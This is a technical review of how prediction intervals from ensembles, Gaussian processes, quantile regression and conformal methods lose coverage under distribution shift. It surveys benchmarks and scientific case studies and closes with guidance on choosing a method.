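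The corrected methods met their coverage guarantee in distribution, covering at least 94.6% of test points on every dataset. Under soft shift, most coverage averages fell by only a few percentage points, but coverage in the worst group was usually 5 to 10 points below the average. For concrete, yachts and the compressor, the groups are bands of the shift variable, so low coverage in the worst group means that the intervals fail at the far end of the shift, where an engineer most needs them. The Gaussian process with a scaled margin lost the least coverage, because its intervals widen as the training data thin out.

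Under hard shift, no method in the table came near 95% coverage. The best method covered 75%, with intervals that were on average two-thirds as wide as the target's range.

### Errors grew faster than widths

By a rough calculation, larger errors explain most of the drop. If errors are normally distributed and grow by a factor g while the interval keeps its width, a 95% interval contains a share 2Φ(1.96/g) − 1 of the new values, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 84% for g = 1.4, 41% for g = 3.6 and 2% for g = 70. The average over the seven growth factors in the first table is 45%, compared with an observed 48% for the constant margin, which cannot widen.

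To do better, a method has to widen its intervals as its errors grow. The deep ensemble and the Gaussian process did widen them, but by too little or in the wrong places. Across all 77 combinations of method and dataset, growth in error and loss of coverage had a rank correlation of 0.74. This gives users a simple check, since a rise in the typical error on the first few measurements after deployment suggests that the intervals have also become unreliable.

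However, the constant margin, NGBoost and the quantile forest had the three smallest errors under hard shift, but their coverage was only 40% to 55%. The deep ensemble's errors were about twice as large, yet its coverage was 60% because its intervals were wider.

The ensemble's widths also tracked its errors far better than the other methods' widths did. The median rank correlation between width and error was 0.65 for the ensemble, 0.22 to 0.23 for the quantile forest and boosted quantile trees, and about zero for the constant margin. A single correction factor might therefore recover much of the ensemble's coverage, though Lawal and colleagues did not test one. A single factor would not help the tree models much, because their widths contain little information about the errors.

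How much the Gaussian process's extra interval width improved coverage depended on the kernel. The default squared exponential kernel covered every compressor case, but its intervals were too wide to be useful. Tuning replaced it with a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions, and coverage fell from 100% to 80% without a conformal margin and from 100% to 54% with a scaled one. On the buildings data, tuning usually helped, raising coverage from 8% to 48% without the margin and from 25% to 72% with it. Nothing in the training data distinguished these two cases in advance.

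### Extrapolation against conditional shift

Average coverage was 46% on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the two with conditional shift. Lawal and colleagues conclude that the type of shift matters more than the method. The evidence for this is weaker than the gap suggests, because the shifts also differed in severity. Errors grew by factors of only 1.4 and 2 on the two conditional datasets, but by 3.6 or more on four of the five extrapolation datasets. A large conditional shift can lower coverage as much as extrapolation does. In the laboratory's example, an instrument drift of 2 cut coverage from 95% to 48%.

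Conditional shift is also harder to notice. On the air-quality data, coverage on held-out hours before December was 93% to 97%. From December to March, monthly coverage was 69% to 74% for the Gaussian process, 77% to 84% for the deep ensemble and 86% to 93% for conformalised quantile regression. Coverage dropped as soon as winter began and stayed low, so validation on the earlier months did not reveal the drop.

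The Gaussian processes did worst on these data, although they had the highest average coverage under hard shift. Their intervals widen as a query gets farther from the training inputs, and here the new inputs were close to the training inputs.

### Tuning that did not transfer, and no clear winner

Tuning on the training side improved intervals in distribution and under soft shift. The improvement on validation data had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the improvement on in-distribution test data and 0.40 with the improvement under soft shift. Under hard shift the correlation was 0.04, and the tuned model beat the default settings 49% of the time. The average effect was close to zero because large gains and losses cancelled out. Changing the kernel made the interval score of the conformal Gaussian process 419% worse on the compressor data and 60% better on the buildings data.

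Users who expect to extrapolate should therefore report results for several kernels or architectures and treat the differences as part of the uncertainty. The laboratory could do this at x = 14, where its squared exponential kernels gave the intervals [17.0, 25.7] and [1.8, 40.9] and the straight-line kernel gave about 38 ± 2.0.

Lawal and colleagues also tested whether any method was consistently better than the others. They ranked the 11 methods by interval score on each dataset and applied a Friedman test, which checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. The differences were not significant on in-distribution data (p = 0.23), under soft shift (p = 0.24) or under hard shift (p = 0.63). Under hard shift, no method had the best score on more than two datasets. On the yacht data, the method with the best score, the Gaussian process with a scaled margin, covered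 only 32% of the values.

With seven datasets, such a test can miss real differences, so this result does not show that the methods are equally good. It is still a reason not to choose a method for extrapolation by its average benchmark rank.

The benchmark has other limits. Each dataset has one shift variable and one threshold, so the results do not show how coverage falls with distance from the training data. Three of the datasets come from simulators and one from towing-tank tests, and only the air-quality data follow a real device over time. Running five seeds measures variation between training runs, but not between power plants. The researchers tested only 95% intervals. Larger training sets and more tuning could change individual results, although the overall pattern was the same with default settings.

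### Earlier tests on images

Before 2025, most large tests of uncertainty under shift used classifiers, which assign an input to one of several categories. In the best-known example, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues trained image models on clean photographs and tested them on versions with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities. They also tested models that classify text and models that predict clicks on online advertisements.

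Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling, which corrects a classifier's probabilities with a single constant fitted on held-out data, worked well on clean images and under slight distortion but failed under stronger distortion. On the advertising data, it did worse under shift than no correction. Deep ensembles did best on most measures, except on a small dataset of handwritten digits, where a Bayesian neural network did best. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

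Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, measured coverage and width instead. For a classifier, the equivalent of a 95% interval is the smallest set of categories whose predicted probabilities add up to 95%, and its width is the number of categories in the set. The sets grew as the images became more distorted, but not enough to keep coverage at 95%. Kompa, Snoek and Beam suggest that growing width could still serve as a rough signal that the data have shifted.

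The regression tests covered nine datasets without any shift. Gaussian processes averaged more than 95% coverage, while the ensembles' intervals were much too narrow. The ensembles used only the spread of predictions from 40 ordinary networks, which leaves out the noise in the data, so the comparison is not evidence against deep ensembles whose networks also output a variance.

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, tested regression intervals under distribution shift on eight image datasets. They calibrated 90% intervals on validation images for five common methods, including deep ensembles and quantile regression. Without shift, all five had almost exactly 90% coverage.

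When counting cells in synthetic microscope images, the deep ensemble's coverage dropped to about 59% when the training images had 50 to 150 cells and the test images had 1 to 200. Each narrowing of the training range lowered coverage further. On six sets of real images, no method reached 90%. Coverage was 82% to 89% on the two sets with the mildest shifts, satellite images of different African countries and brain scans of different patients. It was 60% to 80% for predicting the volume of the heart's left ventricle, where the training images showed the heart at the end of a contraction and the test images showed it full.

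### Refusing the unfamiliar images

Gustafsson and colleagues also let the model withhold predictions. They fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the network's internal features on the training images, then withheld the prediction for any new image whose features were less likely under this mixture than those of 95% of the validation images. On the cell counts, this raised the coverage of a single network with a variance output from 54% to 89%, while the model still made predictions for 54% of the images.

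From these figures, the model seems to have refused mostly images from outside its training range. If the test counts are spread evenly, about half of the images lie in that range, and the model should accept 95% of those, or 48% of all images. The other accepted images, about 6% of the total, would then come from outside the range, which means the model accepted about one in eight of the unfamiliar images.

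On the heart images the same method refused 29% of cases, yet coverage rose only from 73% to 75%. Coverage on the refused images must therefore have been about 68%, hardly lower than on the ones it answered. The model refused images that looked unusual, but these were not the ones it got wrong. The researchers could not explain why the method worked on synthetic images and not on real ones, but suggested that real images may need a better model of which inputs are familiar.

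### Where the tests agree and differ

In all of these studies, intervals that were well calibrated on familiar data did not stay well calibrated on shifted data. Gustafsson et al. and Lawal et al. found this even for conformal intervals, which come with a formal guarantee. Gustafsson et al. warn that such guarantees can give a false sense of security to users who do not check the underlying assumption.

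Ensembles came out best in Ovadia and colleagues' tests and in the 2023 image benchmark, but ranked in the middle in the 2026 engineering benchmark. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Uncertainty in classification has an upper limit, because a set of all ten categories always contains the right one, whereas no finite interval is certain to contain the true value of a number. Distorted images also still show the same objects, while an older concrete specimen has a strength absent from the training data. Finally, the image studies compared only neural networks, while the engineering benchmark included trees and Gaussian processes, and its ensembles had the second-largest errors under hard shift.

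Other recent tests found similar failures. In *SteelAgent* (2026), 90% intervals for the tensile strength of steel, from conformalised quantile regression, contained only 37.6% of the test values when the test data came from a source absent from training. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) found a much milder failure when it tested a five-network ensemble on two fusion devices, Alcator C-Mod and the newer SPARC. The ensemble's calibration error, which is zero for a perfect model, rose from 0.031 on C-Mod to 0.089 on the SPARC cases with the most extreme plasma shapes and pressures.

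The fusion model's intervals use Student's t-distribution to allow for the small number of networks. With five networks, this raises the 95% multiplier from 1.96 to 2.78. For the laboratory's five means at x = 14, the interval is 33 ± 4.4 before adding noise, which still excludes 38. The larger multiplier allows for chance variation among the networks, but not for an error they all share.

Uncertainty can even fall under shift. On a dataset of people's incomes, Blørstad and colleagues found that a deep ensemble's total uncertainty fell from 0.291 to 0.253 when they moved extreme cases into the test set. The disagreement between networks rose slightly, from 0.027 to 0.031, but the estimated noise fell by more. The lower total could be correct if the extreme cases are easier to classify, but a threshold on total uncertainty would have flagged fewer of the unfamiliar cases than of the familiar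 ones.

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested for this problem using synthetic classification data with a known answer. All six of their methods were reasonably well calibrated on familiar data, but none of the neural networks consistently became less certain away from that data. They warn against generalizing beyond their three datasets.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage outside its data

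Better methods may narrow these gaps, but no method can guarantee coverage outside its data without knowledge from elsewhere. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) says flexible models fail because they assume almost nothing about how the data arise. Measurements make up for this lack of assumptions only within the range of the data.

The laboratory's example can be turned into a proof. Suppose that y = 10 + 2x plus noise up to x = 10, as before, but that y is exactly c at x = 14, where c can be any number. A method that uses only the measurements between 0 and 10 has the same chance of returning a given interval whatever c is, because those measurements do not depend on c. To guarantee 95% coverage at x = 14, its interval must contain c at least 95% of the time for every c. Any bounded interval misses every c that is large enough, so at least 95% of the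 method's intervals must be infinite.

More measurements between 0 and 10 would not change this, and neither would a better network, more careful tuning or conformal calibration, because none of them adds data outside that range. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) show in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* that, in general, data do not determine the mean or the quantiles of y at inputs outside the range of the data, so any inference there needs an additional assumption.

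A related result applies even when the relation between input and output stays the same and only the frequency of the inputs changes. Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, proved that if neither the size of the shift at each input nor the distribution of y given x is known, any method that guarantees coverage from a finite sample must return infinitely long intervals with high probability. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) has a similar theorem and notes that it does not apply when the shift is known.

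Shift within the range of the old inputs has milder practical consequences than extrapolation. The user can estimate the shift from unlabelled data and correct for it, and coverage then approaches the nominal level as the sample grows. Outside that range, such corrections fail. *Engression* (2023) explains that the weights conformal methods use to correct for the shift tend to infinity where the density of the training data tends to zero.

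These theorems rule out guarantees, but intervals can still perform well under distribution shift. The straight-line kernel's interval at x = 14 is nearly ideal, although its input is completely new. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves that the loss of coverage is at most a weighted average of total variation distances between the distributions of sets of errors. Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1. A shift that leaves the distribution of the errors unchanged therefore causes no loss of coverage.

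When the laboratory's instrument drifts by 2, the distance between the old and new error distributions is 0.68, so coverage can fall by at most 68 percentage points. It falls by 47. For the tree model at x = 14, whose errors are around 9 instead of 0, the distance is almost 1, so the bound is useless. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) adds that estimating this distance is impractical without knowing the densities of both distributions.

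### Knowledge from outside the data

Pfister and Bühlmann sort the assumptions that make extrapolation possible into three groups. A user can assume a formula for the function (such as a straight line), assume a property of it (such as smoothness or a steady rise), or rely on a mechanism (such as a law of physics). Ordinary models already make such assumptions implicitly. A tree ensemble, for instance, assumes that the function is constant beyond the data. Lawal and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear winner to the fact that the assumption that fits the physics differs between datasets.

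Pfister and Bühlmann propose a weaker assumption, that the function changes no faster outside the data than somewhere inside them. Suppose the laboratory estimates that the slope stays between 1.5 and 2.5 for x from 0 to 10. Starting from a mean of 30 at x = 10, the mean at x = 14 must then lie between 36 and 40. Adding the noise gives an interval of about [34, 42], which contains 38. This interval is twice as wide as the ideal one but much more useful than the Gaussian process's [1.8, 40.9], and it widens with distance from the data, as it should.

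If the quantity levels off at 30 after x = 10, as many physical quantities eventually do, the same interval misses completely. The measurements cannot show which of these will happen, but an engineer who knows the process might be able to tell. Even knowing only that y cannot fall as x rises would let the laboratory put a lower bound of about 28 on a reading at x = 14, though not an upper bound.

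The other source of outside knowledge is new measurements from the region in question, and a few are enough to expose a bad interval. One reading at x = 14 would fall above the deep ensemble's interval about 95% of the time, and almost always above those of the quantile network, the tree model and the tight Gaussian process. A correct 95% interval would miss two independent readings in a row only once in 400 times. Milder failures take more readings to detect. If an interval method has 60% coverage in the new conditions, as the ensemble did on average under hard shift, 20 independent readings will include at least four misses 98% of the time. A well-calibrated method would produce that many misses less than 2% of the time.

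## Choosing a method: cost and results in scientific use

Lawal and colleagues found that no method was consistently best in their October 2026 benchmark, so the choice between ensembles, quantile regression and Gaussian processes depends mostly on a laboratory's resources and the kind of data it has. Several scientific groups have compared methods on their own instruments and simulations, and their results help show which features of a problem matter.

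### What each family costs

The table compares an ensemble of five networks, a quantile model, and a sparse Gaussian process with N training cases and M inducing points.

| | Deep ensemble | Quantile regression | Sparse Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Five | One for a network with several outputs, one per quantile for boosted trees | One, with more work per step |
| Memory | Five copies of the network | One model | An M × M matrix, plus an N × M matrix in Titsias's version |
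| Time per prediction | Five evaluations | One evaluation | M kernel evaluations for the mean, about M² multiplications for the variance |
| Data needed | Enough to train a network | The most, because few measurements lie near each bound | The fewest, if the kernel suits the function |
| Many inputs | Suitable | Suitable | Usually needs features learned by a network |
| Many outputs | Suitable, and the members show how errors in different outputs are related | Two bounds per output, with no link between outputs | Cheap if the outputs share a kernel, but they then share one relative width too |

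Correcting a 95% interval on held-out data takes at least 19 more cases for any of the three, and preferably several hundred.

The memory and computation an ensemble needs grow with the size of its networks. In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025) worked on a problem with two inputs and 80,000 training cases, for which a network with 963 weights was enough. Their ensemble of 40 such networks has about 39,000 weights, which fit in 0.3 megabytes. The matrix for an exact Gaussian process on the same data takes 51 gigabytes. Titsias's sparse method with 1,000 inducing points needs about 0.6 gigabytes, and computing one variance takes a million multiplications, about 26 times as many as evaluating all 40 networks. With networks of ten million weights, the ensemble is slower than the sparse Gaussian process.

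The laboratory has only 400 measurements, so it does not need a sparse method. An exact Gaussian process needs a 1.3-megabyte matrix and about 21 million operations per fit, which take a fraction of a second. Grogan and colleagues put the practical limit of exact Gaussian processes at around 10,000 cases.

Computing time and memory can also determine which methods a study compares. The Booster at Fermilab accelerates protons, and small errors in the current of its bending magnets make the beam scrape the walls. Engineers want to train a controller by trial and error, so they need a model of the machine on which mistakes do no harm. Schram, Rajput and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Aware ML-based surrogate models for particle accelerators*, built such a model with three kinds of uncertainty estimate. They left out ensembles because training several models and running all of them for each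 prediction would be slow and take too much memory.

That argument seems weak for this application. The real controller has 66 milliseconds per cycle, but it trains on a model that runs offline. The dropout network that Schram and colleagues did include also needs many evaluations per prediction. A follow-up paper, *Uncertainty Aware Deep Learning for Particle Accelerators* (Rajput, Schram and Somayaji, 2023), reports training times of two to three hours on one graphics processor, so training five networks would have taken 10 to 15 hours. The argument is stronger for a model that has to run inside the control loop on limited hardware.

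### Noisy measurements of an electron beam

The Linac Coherent Light Source at the SLAC laboratory uses bunches of electrons to produce X-ray pulses. Physicists want to know how the current varies along each bunch, but measuring this directly destroys the bunch. Convery, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Virtual Diagnostic of Particle Accelerators*, trained neural networks to predict this current profile from a spectrum that instruments can record without disturbing the beam. They had 4,046 shots and held out a random 20% for testing.

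In one study, researchers built ensembles in three ways: with different random starts, different subsets of the data, and bagging, which varies both. Bagging with 16 networks had the smallest error. The ensemble's band was the mean prediction plus or minus two standard deviations of the 16 predictions, with no term for noise. For quantile regression, they trained a separate network for each quantile, so a 90% band with a median took three training runs.

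Convery and colleagues compared the bands by computing the share of each profile that fell inside them, weighting each point by the square of the measured current. Peaks therefore count more than near-zero stretches, so this share is not the same as coverage. The nominal level in the table assumes normal errors for the bagging bands.

| Band | Nominal level | Weighted share inside |
|---|---|---|
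| Bagging, ± 1 standard deviation | 68% | 0.45 |
| Bagging, ± 2 standard deviations | 95% | 0.71 |
| Quantiles, 25% to 75% | 50% | 0.65 |
| Quantiles, 5% to 95% | 90% | 0.97 |

The bagging bands were too narrow, as expected, because the method leaves out the noise. The quantile bands contained more of the data than their nominal level, so they were probably wider than necessary. However, the bagging average gave better central predictions, with a mean squared error about 10% below that of the median network (3.65 against 4.05, in units of 10⁻⁵).

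The bagging bands were narrow but still useful for finding the worst predictions. Convery and colleagues took the largest standard deviation along each profile and rejected any shot where it exceeded 0.0197. This kept 80% of the shots and lowered the mean squared error from 3.65 to 1.85. The rejected fifth must have averaged about 10.9, almost six times the error of the shots they kept. They chose this threshold using the same test shots on which they measured the improvement, so it might be slightly smaller on new shots.

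The method did less well on two-dimensional images of the bunch, where the two-standard-deviation bands had a coverage of only 0.54. This was partly because the networks sometimes predicted the right shape in the wrong place. For one shot, moving the predicted image up by one pixel cut its squared error by 85%. An interval for each pixel describes this kind of error poorly, because a small displacement makes many pixels wrong at once. An interval for the position of the image would be narrower and more useful.

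More recent work on noisy data has usually kept the noise term, and the 2025 study of Mars rover spectra shows the difference it makes.

### Thousands of wavelengths and 375 rocks

The rover Curiosity fires a laser at Martian rocks and records the spectrum of light from the resulting plasma. Scientists use this spectrum to estimate how much of each of nine oxides the rock contains. Hinds, Koermer and Geyer (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained networks for this task on spectra of rocks with known composition. Each spectrum has 5,605 wavelengths, but the training set contains only 375 rocks, with around 225 spectra from each. They split the data by rock.

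They compared three approximations to Bayesian inference: an ensemble; a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around one trained network; and variational Bayes, one way of training a Bayesian neural network. For each oxide, all three used the same noise estimate. The table gives results for 95% intervals, averaged over the nine oxides. Values with a unit are in percentage points of the rock's weight.

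| Method | Error (root mean square) | Coverage | Width | Interval score | Coverage, potassium oxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 1.82 | 99% | 5.02 | 5.56 | 98% |
| Laplace | 1.92 | 96% | 4.44 | 6.18 | 87% |
| Variational Bayes | 2.17 | 95% | 4.65 | 6.70 | 80% |

The ensemble has the best average score, but almost four-fifths of its lead over the Laplace approximation comes from potassium oxide. On the other eight oxides, their scores differ by only 2.5%. With 48 test rocks, each rock accounts for about two percentage points of coverage, so the differences in average coverage are also small. The 80% coverage for potassium oxide is too low to be due to chance.

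The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was more informative because it tended to be larger for rocks with larger errors, while variational Bayes gave nearly the same uncertainty for every rock and the Laplace approximation gave almost none. On 253 spectra from Mars, the epistemic share of the variance also rose most for the ensemble, by an amount that varied between oxides. This rise shows that the networks' predictions differed more on Mars, but not whether their intervals were wide enough, because the true composition of most of these rocks is unknown.

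The ensemble also took more computation to train than its final size suggests. Hinds and colleagues trained 30 networks and discarded 19 that predicted only a constant with a very large noise variance. The laboratory should check each member for this failure before averaging, because a failed member would add a large and meaningless spread.

Hinds and colleagues did not test quantile regression or Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process would probably need a network to extract features from the spectra first.

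### When the machine changes its behaviour

The Fermilab study used this kind of combination. Schram and colleagues gave three networks the same convolutional layers and changed only how they produced uncertainty. The first used dropout and a learned variance, the second had one output layer per quantile, and the third ended in a Gaussian process that used 256 random features in place of a full kernel. To the Gaussian process's training loss they added a penalty, which encourages the distance between two inputs' features to stay between 0.75 and 1.25 times the distance between the inputs.

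The magnet current surges regularly when a neighbouring ring, the Main Injector, runs at high current. Schram and colleagues removed those periods from the training data, then tested the networks on data without the surges and on a sample that included them. The calibration gap in the table is the average difference between nominal level and actual coverage, in percentage points. Errors are for data scaled from 0 to 1.

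| Model | Error, familiar | Error, with surges | Calibration gap, familiar | Calibration gap, with surges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout network | 0.032 | 0.104 | 2.0 | 25.2 |
| Quantile network | 0.029 | 0.076 | 1.5 | 27.5 |
| Random-feature Gaussian process | 0.030 | 0.088 | 1.4 | 9.1 |

The three methods performed almost equally on familiar data. With the surges included, the quantile network made the best predictions but had the worst intervals. All three were overconfident, but the Gaussian process was much less so.

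In a further test, they raised one important input step by step until it left the range of the training data. The Gaussian process's uncertainty grew the most, while the quantile network's stayed very small. No true values exist for these invented inputs, so the test shows only how each method's uncertainty changed.

The result supports distance-aware methods for machines that may enter unfamiliar states, but Schram and colleagues tested their own method on only one machine and one kind of shift. In the 2023 follow-up, Rajput and colleagues found that the Gaussian process's uncertainty was at least twice as large during the surges as elsewhere. They also warned that the number of random features limits how well the Gaussian process can represent uncertainty.

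The quantile network's narrow intervals seem to contradict the SLAC result, where the quantile band became abnormally wide on a shot from a different operating mode of the accelerator. But the SLAC result is a single shot, so it is weak evidence that quantile bands will widen on other unfamiliar inputs.

### Simulators and other sources without noise

Simulations of fluid flow are usually too coarse to resolve turbulence, so they rely on a formula for its effect, called a closure. Grogan and colleagues trained models to imitate a known closure with two inputs and three outputs. The training values came from a formula and contained no noise, so the spread of the ensemble's members could serve as the whole uncertainty.

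The sign of one quantity, D, divides the inputs into two regions where the formula behaves differently. Grogan and colleagues first trained on the full range, then on each region alone, and tested on the full range each time. The table gives root-mean-square errors in thousandths. The calibration error is the area between the reliability curve and the diagonal, which is 0 for a calibrated model and at most 0.5.

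| Method | Error, full range | Error, D ≥ 0 only | Error, D ≤ 0 only | Calibration error in the same three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 40 | 0.46 | 37.6 | 41.4 | 0.10, 0.14, 0.12 |
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.02 | 17.7 | 27.6 | 0.40, 0.36, 0.29 |
| Sparse Gaussian process | 1.68 | 20.5 | 59.0 | 0.34, 0.29, 0.14 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.85 | 42.7 | 58.9 | 0.14, 0.49, 0.44 |

The exact Gaussian process made the best predictions in all three cases. The sparse Gaussian process lost this advantage on the full range, where its error was 78 times the exact model's and nearly three times a single network's. Grogan and colleagues suggest that 1,000 inducing points were too few to describe the whole input space. The two Gaussian processes also had different kernels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the inducing points.

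The ensemble was better calibrated and had the best likelihood in both tests outside the training region. Its spread also followed the errors more closely. When the models were trained on D ≤ 0, the other methods' uncertainty grew with distance from the data, even though the largest error was not at the farthest point. However, the ensemble was overconfident just outside the training region, while the Gaussian processes were often too cautious where their errors were small. Grogan and colleagues judged the ensemble the best method overall. An engineer who needs the most accurate prediction and isn't harmed by wide intervals could reasonably choose the exact Gaussian process.

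Dropout may have performed poorly because Grogan and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.1%. With 60 hidden units, about 94% of evaluations would switch off none of them, so the predictions hardly differ and the estimated uncertainty is close to zero however large the error is.

Machine-learned interatomic potentials are another case with little noise. These networks learn from quantum-mechanical calculations to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. The review *Uncertainty Quantification for In Silico Chemistry* points out that their intervals describe the difference from the reference calculation. An interval with perfect coverage can therefore still miss the result of an experiment.

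*Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* compared four ways of building an ensemble of 100 models, using 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms in graphene, graphite and diamond. The models differed in their resampled training data, the units that dropout switched off, their random starts, or when they were saved as "snapshots" during a single training run. On familiar data, snapshots performed almost the same as 100 networks with separate random starts, but needed one training run instead of 100. Each prediction still requires evaluating every snapshot.

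The resampled ensemble's spread correlated most strongly with the errors but was often too small. The researchers suspect this is because many of the training arrangements are successive frames of the same simulation. Resampling nearly identical frames changes the training set very little.

They then stretched and compressed each crystal by up to 10% and compared the predicted energies with new quantum-mechanical calculations. For diamond, most of the calculated energies lay outside the one-standard-deviation band. As the crystal left the range of the training data, the spread of every ensemble at first grew more slowly than the error, then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. For graphene and graphite, the spread levelled off or fell only when they extended the range to 20%. SchNet, a different type of network, was also overconfident, and in some cases its spread levelled off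 too.

Raising the dropout rate widened the bands, but at 80% the network could no longer learn and predicted nearly constant energies. The researchers also tested whether the spread fell because units were reaching their maximum output. Those units were at their limits for strongly compressed graphene, as expected, but also near its normal spacing, so this cannot be the full explanation.

### One network with a variance, or many without?

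An ensemble of 100 potentials makes every step of a simulation 100 times slower, so chemists have looked for a single network that could replace it. In 2023, *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* compared ensembles with three single-network methods and found that none of the three consistently did better than ensembles.

Wimer, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the performance of uncertainty quantification methods for neural network-based interatomic potentials*, tuned each method separately because the same settings would not necessarily suit all of them. With enough data, networks that predict their own variance were competitive with ensembles. With sparse data, those networks tended to overestimate the error, while ensembles tended to underestimate it. They also found that performance depended strongly on the settings, so a comparison that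 tunes only one method will probably favour it.

In sparse regions, overestimating the uncertainty sends some good predictions to be checked by a slow calculation, while underestimating it lets bad ones through. A group that has time for extra calculations might therefore prefer the single network, at least within the range of its data. Adding the two variances, as a deep ensemble does, would tend to reduce the underestimate, but Wimer and colleagues caution that the two estimates can overlap, which makes their sum too large.

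### Large pretrained models

Many chemists now start from a foundation model, a large network that others have trained on a wide range of materials, and adapt it to their own problem. Training an ensemble of five such models from scratch is rarely realistic. Most recent methods for prediction intervals leave the body of the network unchanged and work on its last layers.

Bilbrey, Firoz and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Network Potential Foundation Models*, applied ensembles and quantile regression to a model called MACE-MP-0. For the ensemble, they retrained only the final readout layers several times. For quantile regression, they changed the last readout layer to predict an upper and a lower quantile. They concluded that the uncertainties from the two methods are distinct measures of prediction quality, as the theory would suggest.

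*Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models* uses several output modules that all take the same description of each atom's surroundings as input. This is a shallow ensemble, so its members share any errors from the common layers.

The potential in *PET-MAD as a lightweight universal interatomic potential for advanced materials modeling* estimates uncertainty without additional training. It uses the covariance of the last layer's features over the training set, which adds almost no computation to each prediction. In effect, this is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel on the network's features. Users can also sample a set of last layers from it and run each one through a longer calculation, as they would with the members of an ensemble. For very large models, the three families therefore differ less in computation than they do in the table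 at the start of this section. The method still has the weakness of deep kernels, because a material unlike those in the training set will receive a small uncertainty if its features are similar to theirs.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous ensemble enables a universal uncertainty metric for atomistic foundation models*, combined existing pretrained potentials into one ensemble. They report that disagreement among its models strongly tracked the true errors across diverse chemistries and structures, and reliably ranked individual atomic arrangements by risk. This approach requires no further training, but every prediction requires running several large models.

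### An ensemble in daily operation

Weather services were using ensembles long before they used machine learning. Since 1992, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run sets of physics simulations from slightly different starting conditions. On 1 July 2025 it began running a machine-learned counterpart, AIFS ENS, alongside them. The centre reported that the new system outperformed the physics-based ensemble on many measures, by up to 20%.

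One network produces all 51 members of each forecast, using different random noise for each. It is trained to minimize a version of the continuous ranked probability score that allows for a small number of members, so training directly rewards the right amount of spread. In a deep ensemble, the spread is a by-product of starting each network from different random weights.

Forecasters compare an ensemble's spread with the error of its average. If the ensemble is reliable, the true weather behaves like one more member. Suppose that the members and the truth vary independently around the same centre with variance V. The average of K members then has variance V/K, and its mean squared error is V + V/K. The root-mean-square error should therefore equal the spread multiplied by √((K + 1)/K), which is 1.01 for 50 members and 1.10 for five. Forecasters compute the error and the spread over many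 dates and places, separately for each number of days ahead.

An ensemble's spread can match its forecast error on average yet be too large on calm days and too small on stormy ones, so a careful check also groups the forecasts by their predicted spread. Weather services can do this because observations arrive for every forecast within days. The Mars rover's scientists can rarely make this check, and at SLAC each check uses up an electron bunch.

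### Where the studies conflict

The SLAC, Fermilab, turbulence, Mars and carbon studies all compared uncorrected intervals, so some of the disagreement about which method is best calibrated matters less than it seems. At SLAC, bagging's two-standard-deviation bands had a coverage of 0.71, which is what normal errors about 1.9 times as large as the spread would produce. In that case, making every band 1.9 times as wide would restore the expected 95%. For anyone who intends to calibrate, the accuracy of a method's predictions and how well it ranks the errors are better reasons to choose it than its raw coverage.

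In the Fermilab result, all three networks were almost perfectly calibrated on familiar data, so a correction factor calculated from those data would have been close to 1 and would have left the intervals too narrow during the surges.

The findings conflict most sharply on whether the spread of an ensemble's predictions keeps growing with its error. Liu and colleagues found that the spread tracked the error, but in the carbon study it eventually fell. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues combined independently developed models, whereas the carbon ensembles had 100 members with the same architecture and essentially the same data, and therefore the same blind spots. The two studies also tested the spread in different ways, and a ranking based on it can be good across many ordinary materials but still fail for a crystal under extreme compression.

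Gaussian processes did well outside the training data at Fermilab, though their intervals were too narrow. On turbulence their results were mixed, and their intervals were often too wide. The width far from the data depends on the kernel, its constants and, at Fermilab, the learned features, so both results probably need testing before anyone relies on them for a new problem.

### Matching the method to the problem

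These results, together with the costs, suggest the following starting points.

- With up to about 10,000 cases, few inputs and a smooth function, use an exact Gaussian process. Build any trend that the engineers expect into the kernel. With more cases, use a sparse one, and compare it with an exact model on a subset to see how much accuracy the inducing points lose.
- With plenty of noisy data, skewed errors and little time per prediction, use quantile regression with a conformal correction. Add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, because its width is no guide to them.
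- With many inputs or outputs, and a network that is affordable to train several times, use a deep ensemble whose members also predict a variance. This suits a user who needs to know which predictions to check first.
- If the training values come from a deterministic simulator, the spread of ordinary networks is enough, after rescaling on held-out cases.
- If the model is too large to retrain, use a method that works on its last layers, or combine it with pretrained models from other groups.
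- If the system may enter states that the training data do not include, none of these methods is sufficient without measurements from those states or an assumption about the function there.

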